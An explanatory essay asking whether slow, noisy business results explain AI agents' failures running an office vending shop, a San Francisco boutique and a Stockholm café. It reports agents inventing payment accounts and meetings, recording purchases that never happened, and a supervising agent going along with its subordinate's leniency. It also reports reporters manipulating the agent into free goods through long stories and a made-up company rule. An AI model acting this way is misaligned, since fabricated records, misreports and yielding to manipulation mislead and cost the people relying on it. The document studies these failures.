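# Slow, noisy business results and immediate test scores as feedback for AI agents

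## How does feedback from a test differ from feedback from a business?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools such as email, web search and ordering to pursue a goal someone has given it. Most agents write software or answer customers, but a few have run small businesses. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent sold some goods below cost and passed up profitable offers.

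AI agents may run businesses poorly because language models judge money badly, or because business results give them slow, unclear feedback. Agents do well at programming, where tests show within seconds whether an attempt worked. A shopkeeper who sets a poor price may have no evidence of the mistake for a month except slightly odd sales figures. If feedback is the main problem, agents lack evidence more than judgment, and clearer or earlier results should improve their decisions.

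### The agent, its harness and its notes

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, the harness, makes it an agent. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where information is kept and how observations come back. In a shop, the harness might pass the model a customer's message. The model writes a command to change a price, and the harness carries it out at the checkout and returns a confirmation for the model to read before its next step. The cycle repeats, which is why Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models using tools in a loop.

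Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's result reflects both the model and the harness. If a shop agent never looks at its margins, the model may be careless, or the harness may lack a usable sales report.

The harness also has to work around the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Anything outside the window has no effect on the next decision. A long-running agent soon produces more text than the window holds, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately even as the window fills. Engineers commonly use compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary, and note-taking, in which the agent writes to files outside the window and reads them back later. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable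 structured records and small databases as the usual forms of such memory. The shop agent in Project Vend kept notes on things like current balances and projected cash flow because its full history would have overwhelmed the window. Without summaries or notes, each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted.

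Slow feedback makes an agent's notes more important. Suppose an agent raises the price of a drink on March 1 and reads the month's figures on April 1. Unless it noted the old price, the date of the change and the reason for it, it has nothing to compare the April figures with. Compaction is risky for the same reason. Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can drop details whose importance becomes apparent only later. A price change may seem unimportant on the day it happens, so a summary could leave it out.

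### A failing test and a changed price

In an example coding task from Anthropic, a login system lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent reads the relevant file, edits it and runs two unit tests, which are short programs that check one behavior each. One test passes only if the system rejects an empty password, and the other only if it rejects a missing one. Both finish in seconds. If one fails, little besides the edit can be responsible, so the agent edits again and reruns the tests. It can repeat this many times in a few minutes, and the same code will normally produce the same result.

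Quick, clear results can still be wrong. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents, found that a competent agent fails when the instructions don't say where to save a script but the tests check only one location. In a simulated flight booking, the model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Developers can inspect and repair a faulty test, though.

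Suppose a shop raises the price of a drink from $3.00 to $3.30 and sells nine cans the next day, down from ten the day before. Sales would have varied by a can or two anyway, so the drop is almost no evidence of the price's effect, and the shop has to wait for more sales. Over the month, the weather changes, a rival runs a discount and the drink sells out one Thursday. The month's sales figures reflect all of these as well as the price.

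Large retailers have more data but still need weeks to test a pricing policy. Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* describes one design. Because every visitor must see the same price at the same moment, Amazon compares periods and products rather than groups of customers. It applies the new policy to one group of products and leaves another alone, then discards the first week of data because the effects of the old prices may linger. After collecting perhaps two weeks of usable data, it switches the new policy to the other group and discards another week. If the second half runs as long as the first, the test takes six weeks. This design reduces the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) by 40 to 50%, but the estimate is still quite uncertain.

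Even eight weeks of sales may not show how a price change affects demand. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) examines store records from the 1990s, in which individual stores sometimes kept their prices above or below those of comparable stores nearby. In 63% of 38 such episodes, sales in the product category over the first eight weeks moved in the expected direction, opposite to the price. Across all the episodes, a 10% higher price went with an estimated drop of roughly 3% in units sold, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% fewer units to very slightly more. The price change had already begun in part of the comparison period, which pulls the estimate toward zero. A shopkeeper watching a single store would face similar trouble, with only one episode to learn from.

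### Four properties of an outcome signal

An outcome signal is any information about how a decision turned out, such as a failed test, a sale, a lost customer or a bank balance. Four properties determine how much an agent can learn from it: sparsity, delay, noise and censoring.

A signal is sparse when it arrives rarely compared with the number of decisions taken. An agent that makes 200 edits to a program and gets one verdict at the end has a sparse signal. Delay is the time between a decision and the signal it produces. The two often occur together but they are different: a shop that receives a full record of every sale, always a month late, has abundant signals and a long delay. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the research literature often confounds them. (The survey itself uses "sparse" more broadly, for situations where actions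 seldom make any difference to the outcome.)

The survey also measures delay in steps, whereas a shopkeeper would count days. Both measures matter. If an agent changes one price and makes no other changes for a month, the delay is long, but only one of its decisions could have affected the result. If it changes forty prices, drops a supplier and starts a promotion in the same month, the delay in days is just as long, but the result is much harder to trace to any one decision.

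Noise is variation in results that the decision did not cause, such as the effect of a heat wave or a rival's sale. With enough observations it averages out, at least in principle. Bias does not, and business data contain both. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, analyze a seller who switches at random between a usual price and a small discount to find out how strongly demand responds. Some buyers who arrive at the usual price hold off, expecting the discount to return. Sales at the usual price therefore look worse than they would if that price were permanent, and demand appears more sensitive to price than it is. In the simplest version of the model, where the seller can tell same-day purchases from postponed ones, the apparent sensitivity equals the true one multiplied by

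1 + qγ/(1 − γ),

where q is the chance of a discount in any period and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient buyers are. With q at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, demand looks five and a half times as sensitive as it really is. Running the experiment for longer leaves this factor unchanged, and a seller who trusts the figures may cut a price that should have gone up.

Censoring is the loss of part of the result. In a shop, it usually takes the form of censored demand, where an item is out of stock and the sales it would have made go unrecorded. In *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) write recorded sales as the smaller of demand and stock. If stock remains at the end of the day, sales equal demand, but if the shelf is empty, the seller knows only that demand was at least as large as the stock. If disappointed customers cost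 the business money, the seller cannot calculate the day's true profit without knowing how many there were.

More data of the same kind will not reveal demand beyond what a business stocks. If a shop stocks 10 sandwiches a day and always sells out, its sales record will be the same whether 10 people want one each day or 30 do, however long the shop keeps it. Suppose each unsold sandwich or missed sale costs $1. Staying at 10 loses $20 a day if demand is 30, while ordering 30 loses $20 a day if demand is 10. Ordering 20 loses $10 a day in either case, and no order does better in the worst case. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves that, in general, the guaranteed loss is at least half the smaller of the two unit costs, multiplied by the gap between the stock limit and the highest possible demand.

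The shop can see more of the demand by stocking more for a while, though some sandwiches will go unsold. Han and colleagues show that it doesn't need to stock enough to see all demand. The seller can always see whether the shelf emptied, and under the paper's assumptions about demand, the frequency of stockouts is enough to guide the stock level. Censoring therefore depends partly on the agent's own choices, and an agent that orders cautiously will see low sales that seem to justify small orders.

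### Who receives the signal

The effect of feedback also depends on whether it is used to change the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. These changes persist in every later use of the model. After its month-long shop experiment, Anthropic mentioned this kind of training, with rewards for sound business decisions, only as a longer-term possibility.

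Feedback can also enter the agent's context while it works, without changing its weights, as when a test fails or a customer sends a complaint. This information can improve the agent's next decision, but it is lost with the context unless the agent saves it in its notes.

Test results can also go only to the evaluator. Anthropic defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment after an attempt. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but its grade depends on whether the database contains a reservation. The agent has stopped by the time this is checked, so it never learns whether it passed. Its developers do, and they may use the score to improve the harness or train the next model.

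In the login example, the agent gets immediate feedback because it can run the tests during the task. If the evaluator ran the same tests only after the agent had submitted its work, the agent would get no feedback from them while working. Final benchmark scores usually work this way, so a scored test doesn't always give the agent immediate feedback.

Business simulations grade agents on a final result but also give them information along the way. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days and grades it on the cash it holds at the end, though it can query the company's databases throughout. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by final net worth in a simulated trading business, but they can inspect each day's results as they come in. A poor final score in either test therefore does not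 show that the agent lacked feedback while it was working. That depends on what it could see on the day it made each decision.

### Simulated or real, prompt or delayed

A coding test is artificial and gives quick results, unlike an actual shop, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other. A simulator, a program that models the business, its customers and its suppliers in compressed time, helps to separate these effects because a simulated business is artificial but can still have slow consequences.

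| | Prompt signal | Delayed signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | A simulated customer's reply to a support agent | Cancellations that follow a product decision in a simulated startup |
| **Real** | Clicks on a live website | Sales in the weeks after a store changes its prices |

In tests such as τ-Bench, one language model plays a simulated customer, such as a shopper or an airline passenger, and the agent being tested has to help and gets a reply at the next turn. Clicks arrive nearly as fast and come from real people, but a click is only a proxy, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the result that matters. *Do Price Ranges Increase Click-throughs?* (2016) reports a short live test in which clicks rose, but the test could not show whether the rise would last or whether visitors were merely reacting to something new. Finding out would have taken several weeks or months, by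 which time the feedback would no longer have been fast.

In the simulated startup of Chen and colleagues, revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and mistakes later lead to lost customers and a damaged reputation. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, also runs over a long simulated period. Simulation shortens the wait for researchers, but the agent still has to make many more decisions before it sees the effects of an early one. Pan and colleagues give practical reasons for starting with a simulator. A live business exposes real money and real customers to the model's errors, nobody can undo the losses, and researchers can't recreate the same market conditions to test a second model.

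If agents do badly in a simulated business with delayed consequences as well as in real businesses, the disorder of the real world cannot fully explain their poor results. To show that the delay is a cause, we would need to compare agents facing the same decisions in the same business, but with results that arrive sooner. Comparing a support conversation with a 500-day startup cannot show this, because they differ in much more than how soon results arrive.

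## What happened when agents ran real shops?

The real shops offer no such comparison. An agent ran each business once, and no human manager or second agent did the same job in the same premises. Most of the evidence also comes from the two companies behind the shops, Anthropic and Andon Labs, either directly or through reporters who used their figures. The three main cases are the office shop of 2025, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. They show which mistakes agents made with real money and what the agents could have known at the time, but not how often other agents would make the same mistakes or how much a person would have earned instead.

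### The office shop

Anthropic gave the job to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed the agent Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The storage could hold only about 30 of each product, so Anthropic told Claudius not to order much more than that.

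Claudius could search the web, send emails, keep notes, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had no indication of this and knew Andon Labs only as the company whose staff would restock the shop for an hourly fee. The customers and their money were real, but the companies had partly staged the supply side.

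Some of the mistakes were obvious without any knowledge of the market. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of $85 before delivery costs. It also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Claudius reordered products when stock ran low, but it raised a price because of high demand only once, when it moved Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

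Claudius lost more money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others began ordering them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net value falling most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of them.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It handed out codes on Slack, let other people use them to bargain down prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One discount gave Anthropic employees 25% off, which loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced that it would simplify its prices and drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

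Claudius also got plain facts wrong. For a while it told customers to send payments to an invented account on Venmo, a payment app. On March 31 it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee about restocking, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. If an agent relies on notes to remember its business, a false entry may do harm long after the confusion has passed.

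Claudius did some parts of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It followed a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for unusual items and advertised the service to the whole office. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, even though employees tried to make it misbehave from the start. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less hard to get free items, so its losses from discounts may be larger than a normal shop's.

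Claudius received customers' complaints and offers as soon as they typed them. It also kept track of its stock and could check its notes on cash. But it apparently had to compare purchase and selling prices itself to find out whether an item made money. Anthropic does not describe any regular report of profit by product, and it lists easier-to-use business tools and a system for tracking customers among the likely improvements.

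The threat of bankruptcy was the only penalty in the agent's instructions. The shop lost money over the month, but the companies responded by giving the agent better tools and continuing into a second phase. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better at running the office vending machine. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark without any figures or a human result for comparison.

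### A boutique with a three-year lease

Andon Labs' next shop, Andon Market, had rent to pay and staff to manage. It opened on April 10, 2026, on Union Street in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. According to a New York Times account relayed by the Polish technology site Spider's Web in *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 into an account. They gave an agent named Luna a debit card and the task of running the shop at a profit. The starting money could cover only a little over a third of the $270,000 rent for the full lease.

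According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. It watches the shop through security cameras and has email and a phone line.

Luna set the business up quickly. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), reports that Luna took five minutes to create profiles on three job sites and post the vacancy. About a hundred people applied, and Luna invited 20 of them to video interviews. It found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. People still had to step in at times. Andon Labs' staff had to point out that Luna had its logo printed barely larger than a pea and then failed to reproduce the drawing consistently.

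The choice of stock was harder to explain. A New York Times reporter found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, 2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Nothing had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna to learn that a mug cost $28 or a bar of soap $10. A visitor who didn't bother to ask would leave without buying, and the sales record would not show their interest.

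Sales in the first weeks came to about $2,000. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, put the early loss at about $13,000 (*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*). It also reported Luna's estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day. The staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, so one person on an eight-hour shift costs roughly another $184. If the $500 refers to sales, only about $66 a day would be left to pay for the goods and everything else. The estimate is plausible only if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods, so daily sales would have to be considerably higher.

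Luna still expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna wrote that revenue was growing. That is very little time in which to judge a trend, particularly for a shop that had just been in the news. Luna acknowledged in the post that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that such curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease.

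The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a later New York Times report. Entrepreneur gives no revenue for that period. The German magazine t3n, in *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026), also describes the shop as loss-making. Rent for the four months was $30,000, nearly half of the loss, and any tenant on that lease would have owed it. Without a human-run shop on similar terms for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss came from Luna's decisions and how much from opening a small gift shop on an expensive street.

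Some of Luna's decisions clearly lost the shop sales. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the lateness left the shop closed for hours and lost it sales. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

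The reports disagree about what Luna did before that. Stan writes that it had issued increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training. Entrepreneur counts 27 late arrivals by staff and says Luna only ever answered with some version of "no worries". They may be describing different employees or different months. Either way, Luna acted after a person had told it where to look, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how it would have managed alone.

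Luna had more financial information than Anthropic describes for Claudius. Andon Market's post lists access to the bank account and to purchasing, inventory and sales data, though it adds that some of the tools had bugs or lacked features. Luna could therefore look up recent sales without waiting for the end of the month. The post doesn't include how often Luna used this access. Luna also wrote it as a public reply to skeptics who questioned its competence, so it is weak evidence of what Luna did each day.

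In the same post Luna accepts responsibility, writing "If this store fails, it's my failure", but Andon Labs bears the practical consequences. It formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and plans to keep the shop open for the full three years. If the $62,000 came out of the original account, the remaining $38,000 would cover about five months' rent and nothing else. After that, Andon Labs would presumably have to add money if sales hadn't recovered. A loss therefore leaves Luna with less to spend, but it doesn't threaten closure as it would for an ordinary shopkeeper.

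### A café that ran down its budget

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays the Associated Press's description of Mona's instructions, which were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the internet connection, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities.

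According to Vedomosti, one of Mona's early decisions was to sign a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract. It chose the supplier because signing up was easy, without looking for the cheapest one. Many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that an AI agent cannot hold. The café got power at once, but any extra cost will be spread across the bills, so nobody could tell from the first week's accounts whether the contract was a bad deal.

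The food orders went wrong faster. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first week, when the AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame".

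Mona repeatedly had trouble ordering bread. On some days it ordered too much, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, told the Associated Press that Mona forgot its earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

Mona was better at finding income. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for one cup, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up almost a third of it. The café also received the coffee money up front, about $3.17 a cup, and still has to make each cup as people redeem their codes. A rise in the café's balance in the week of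 that payment would have been a poor measure of ordinary trade.

Landymore judged the café by its spending instead of its revenue and concluded in mid-May that Mona was driving it out of business. By then it had sold $5,700 in goods and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that this was mostly the cost of setting up. In June, a visitor for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) read a different starting sum from a screen on the café's wall, 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), of which 18,486 remained. The screen's count began on March 15, a month before the opening, so it may include early spending that the Associated Press's figure leaves out. The balance had already fallen by another 715 kronor that day, a hint that the losses continued after the setup.

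The Israeli site ynet reports the latest totals in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. During its months running on Gemini, Mona spent about $38,000 and took in about $9,000. The $29,000 difference is slightly more than the starting sum shown on the wall screen.

These results were available without delay. The screen shows revenue and the bank balance in real time, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Oman Observer, so people could see the money running out as it happened. Mona may not have had these numbers in its context when it placed an order. The baristas were also telling Mona about unusable deliveries soon after they arrived. The screen could not show which purchases had caused the balance to fall, or how much the café lost on days when it had no sandwiches to sell.

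As in San Francisco, running out of money did not force the café to close. ynet reports that Andon Labs has accepted losses of tens of thousands of dollars across the two businesses because it wants to learn how agents manage them. The café's survival is therefore no evidence that it can cover its costs.

Lukas Petersson thinks agents do better the simpler the business is, and that the shop and café are messier than a vending machine. A smaller trial fits this view. Before a conference in June, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg reports that the agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. But the businesses differ in their models, tools, rent and customers as well as in complexity, so their results don't show which difference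 mattered most.

The nearest thing to a controlled change came when Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while keeping the same café and staff. According to ynet, the new model focused more on the finances and began cutting back the excessive orders. This suggests that the model's judgment matters as well as the information it gets. But GPT-5.5 took over after the café had already spent heavily on equipment and supplies, including 3,000 gloves, and it may have had a much lower balance. Ample stock and little money would give any model good reason to order less.

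## Which of the shops' mistakes could better feedback have prevented?

The change of model at the Stockholm café doesn't show what the agents lacked. To find out, we first need to separate at least three versions of the feedback explanation. An agent may have had no usable information about results while it worked. It may have had that information but faced no consequence when the shop lost money. Or its developers may have trained it on tasks with quick checks, such as coding problems, without teaching it business judgment.

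### Missing signals, missing stakes or missing training

If the agents made mistakes because they lacked feedback, they should do well when results are prompt and clear but badly when results are late or mixed together. They should correct a mistake once someone points it out, and their decisions should improve as results accumulate. A better sales report should help even if the model stays the same. According to Pan and colleagues, the difficulty is that an agent has to commit money before any sales occur, and later results rarely show which earlier decision was responsible.

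If the agents failed because they had nothing at stake, we would expect them to notice their losses, perhaps even describe them correctly, and carry on regardless. Better reports would then help little, and a demanding boss or a real threat of closure would help more. This explanation is natural for human shopkeepers, who can lose their savings, but it's less clear what a consequence would be for Claudius, which had no savings. A penalty could affect its decisions only by appearing in its context, as a falling balance does, or by changing its weights in later training. Missing stakes would therefore mostly mean missing information or missing training, though pressure in the context might push an agent to act on what it already knows.

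If the agents lacked training, they should make mistakes even when they have all the facts and a clear warning. Correcting one bad price might fix that price, but the agents would misprice the next product in the same way. A fixed procedure could make up for some of the missing judgment, and a model with different training should do better in the same shop with the same information.

### When Claudius could have known better

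Claudius could have recognized some of its mistakes before making them, while others would have taken weeks of sales to detect.

| Mistake | When Claudius could have known | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing up $100 for a $15 six-pack | Before replying | Subtraction |
| Quoting less for metal cubes than they cost | Before quoting | The supplier's price |
| Offering 25% off to nearly all customers | Before the offer, and again when an employee objected | The profit on each item, then the objection |
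| Charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a free supply | When a customer mentioned it | The customer's message |
| Rarely raising the price of popular items | After days or weeks | Sales at different prices |

Claudius needed almost no business knowledge to judge the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, and past sales would not have made the calculation easier. The customer might have backed out, but the risk was small compared with the gain. If the six-pack had cost Claudius $15 and was worth nothing unsold, buying it would still have made money on average if the customer was more than 15% likely to pay, ignoring delivery costs. Claudius could also have asked for payment first.

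Before quoting a price for the metal cubes, Claudius could have checked what they cost by searching the web or emailing its wholesaler. This check could have prevented much of the shop's most visible loss. Claudius would have needed sales data to choose a markup, but not to see that selling below the supplier's price loses money. Mona made a similar mistake by ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove, which a check against a list of the kitchen's equipment would have caught.

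Suppose an item costs the shop $2.00 and normally sells for $3.00, for a profit of $1.00. A 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit to $0.25, a 75% drop in profit. In general, the share of profit lost is the discount divided by the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. Here that is one quarter divided by one third, or 75%.

The shop would have to sell four times as many items to earn the same amount. A discount can make sense if it brings in new customers, but 99% of the shop's customers already qualified for this one. On 100 sales at these example prices, 99 of them to Anthropic employees, profit would fall from $100 to $25.75. Sales would be unlikely to quadruple, because the office had free drinks nearby and the shop had storage for about 30 of each product. Claudius could have worked this out before announcing the discount, although it may not have considered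 how many customers would qualify until an employee told it.

Claudius couldn't see the employee fridge, so it needed outside information about the Coke Zero. A customer gave it that information, and Claudius still didn't change course.

Prices for popular items fit the missing-signal explanation better. A shelf that empties quickly is an early hint that the price is too low, and Claudius watched its stock closely enough to reorder. But only sales could show how much more customers would pay. If each Sumo Citrus cost the shop $1.50, the increase from $2.50 to $2.95 raised the profit per fruit from $1.00 to $1.45, so total profit rose unless sales fell by more than about 31%. A small shop would need time to distinguish a drop of that size from ordinary variation. Claudius made only one such increase, so it gathered very little evidence of what customers would pay, and faster sales reports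 give an agent little information about prices it never tries.

### An objection that worked for a few days

The employee's objection to the discount provided what business results usually lack. It came promptly, identified the decision at fault and gave the reason. Claudius agreed to drop the discount codes but was offering them again within days. If the lack of a clear signal had been the only problem, the objection should have ended the discounts for good.

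One defense is that Claudius again lacked the feedback. The conversation may have dropped out of its context, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius wrote the new policy in its notes. If it didn't, Claudius may no longer have known about the objection when it brought back the discounts. That would be a failure of memory, and an earlier or clearer objection could have been lost in the same way. If the policy was in the notes, Claudius either failed to read it or read it and gave discounts anyway.

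Another defense is that Claudius got plenty of quick feedback, but from people who benefited from its mistakes. A customer can express delight at a discount within seconds, but no one notices the missing 75 cents unless someone calculates it. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Claudius usually resisted attempts to trick it in one or two messages, but always ended up believing people who built up a story over ten or more.

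Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested this when Anthropic installed a machine in their newsroom. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. The business had soon lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to break the system, but their success shows that more feedback can make an agent worse if most of it comes from people asking for lower prices.

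Lukas Petersson described a case in the same interview that is harder to blame on customers. An agent in one of the real shops had roughly $1,600 and tried to buy five items at about $500 each, so the order failed with an error. The agent then bought three, leaving itself about $100. The error was immediate and accurate, but the agent treated it only as a limit on the size of the order, not as a reason to save money. Backlund thinks that models, as currently trained, don't seem to have a notion of conserving resources for later. This is one incident told from memory, but it fits the explanation that the agents lacked training better than the explanation that they lacked a signal.

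Agents don't always look at the information they have, either. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a simulated company's finances, describes two failures of this kind. An agent running on GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation at the start, then relied on increasingly old data for 27 months and stopped engaging until the cash ran out. Another, running on Qwen3.5-397B, kept making forecasts but almost never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. These cases were chosen to illustrate failure, so they don't show how common it is. In both, a more detailed report would have helped only if the agent had opened it and acted on it.

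Longer simulated runs offer a rough test of whether agents improve as results accumulate. *AutoVend* (2026) compares how fast agents running vending machines increased their assets in days 16 to 45 and in days 136 to 165. Daily growth was lower in the later period in 13 of 15 runs. Several agents got better at particular tasks, such as pricing or avoiding waste. The DeepSeek model earned more gross profit in the later period, but higher spending on warehouse space and visits used up most of the gain. Conditions in the simulation also changed over time, so the agents might have learned something and still earned less. The slowdown doesn't prove that feedback failed to help, but it doesn't support the missing-signal explanation either.

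A fairer test would separate what an agent didn't know from what it knew and failed to use. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) does this in a simulated business by comparing agents with a reference policy, a fixed decision rule given only the information the agents have. If the rule also used hidden facts, agents would look careless for missing things they could not have found out. Nobody ran such a comparison in the office shop, but we can guess that any sensible rule given both prices would have accepted the Irn-Bru offer. The same rule might have taken weeks to settle on a price for Sumo Citrus.

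### A boss with sales targets

Anthropic came closest to testing the missing-stakes explanation in the second phase of Project Vend, which it described in December 2025. It added a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash, to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. Seymour could set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it.

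Anthropic found that after Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite Seymour, its chief executive.

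In Latent Space's *Reality*, another podcast interview, Backlund explained how the pressure faded. Seymour insisted on profit margins at first. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would allow an exception, and eventually the two agents would agree. They ran on the same model, so Seymour may have shared the leniency it was supposed to correct. A stricter boss, or one with the power to close the shop, might have had more effect. Still, the switch from discounts to refunds and credits suggests that a target can change how an agent gives money away without stopping it.

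### Helpfulness, tools and memory

Anthropic's explanations for Claudius's mistakes don't depend on slow feedback. The company suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. It also points to missing tools and instructions, and to weak learning and memory.

The model's helpfulness explains the discounts and free items well. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur, which might stock an unusual item once five other people had asked for it. Instead they got an assistant that tried to fulfill each request. As soon as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison read about the setup, he asked whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine, which puts some of the blame on the customers.

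But the Irn-Bru mistake looks more like a failure to notice what an offer was worth than an excess of helpfulness. The customer offered more than six times the online price, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, much as Petersson's entrepreneur would have answered an ordinary request. An agent that was merely too helpful would have bought the drinks, since doing so was both helpful and profitable.

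Missing tools can explain some of the mispricing. In the second phase, Claudius could always see what it had paid for the items in its inventory, and Anthropic prompted it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quoted prices tended to rise and its delivery estimates got longer. Anthropic counts the enforced checks among its most effective changes. Over the course of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

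The purchase price is available before a sale, so displaying it gives Claudius better information without telling it how any decision turned out. This improvement therefore doesn't show that Claudius had needed faster results. We also can't credit the whole improvement to the checks, because Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, improved the instructions and added other tools, while employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Backlund told Latent Space that with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius is generally better at not quoting prices that are too low. That supports the missing-training explanation, but the change could have come from business practice, better general reasoning or less eagerness to please.

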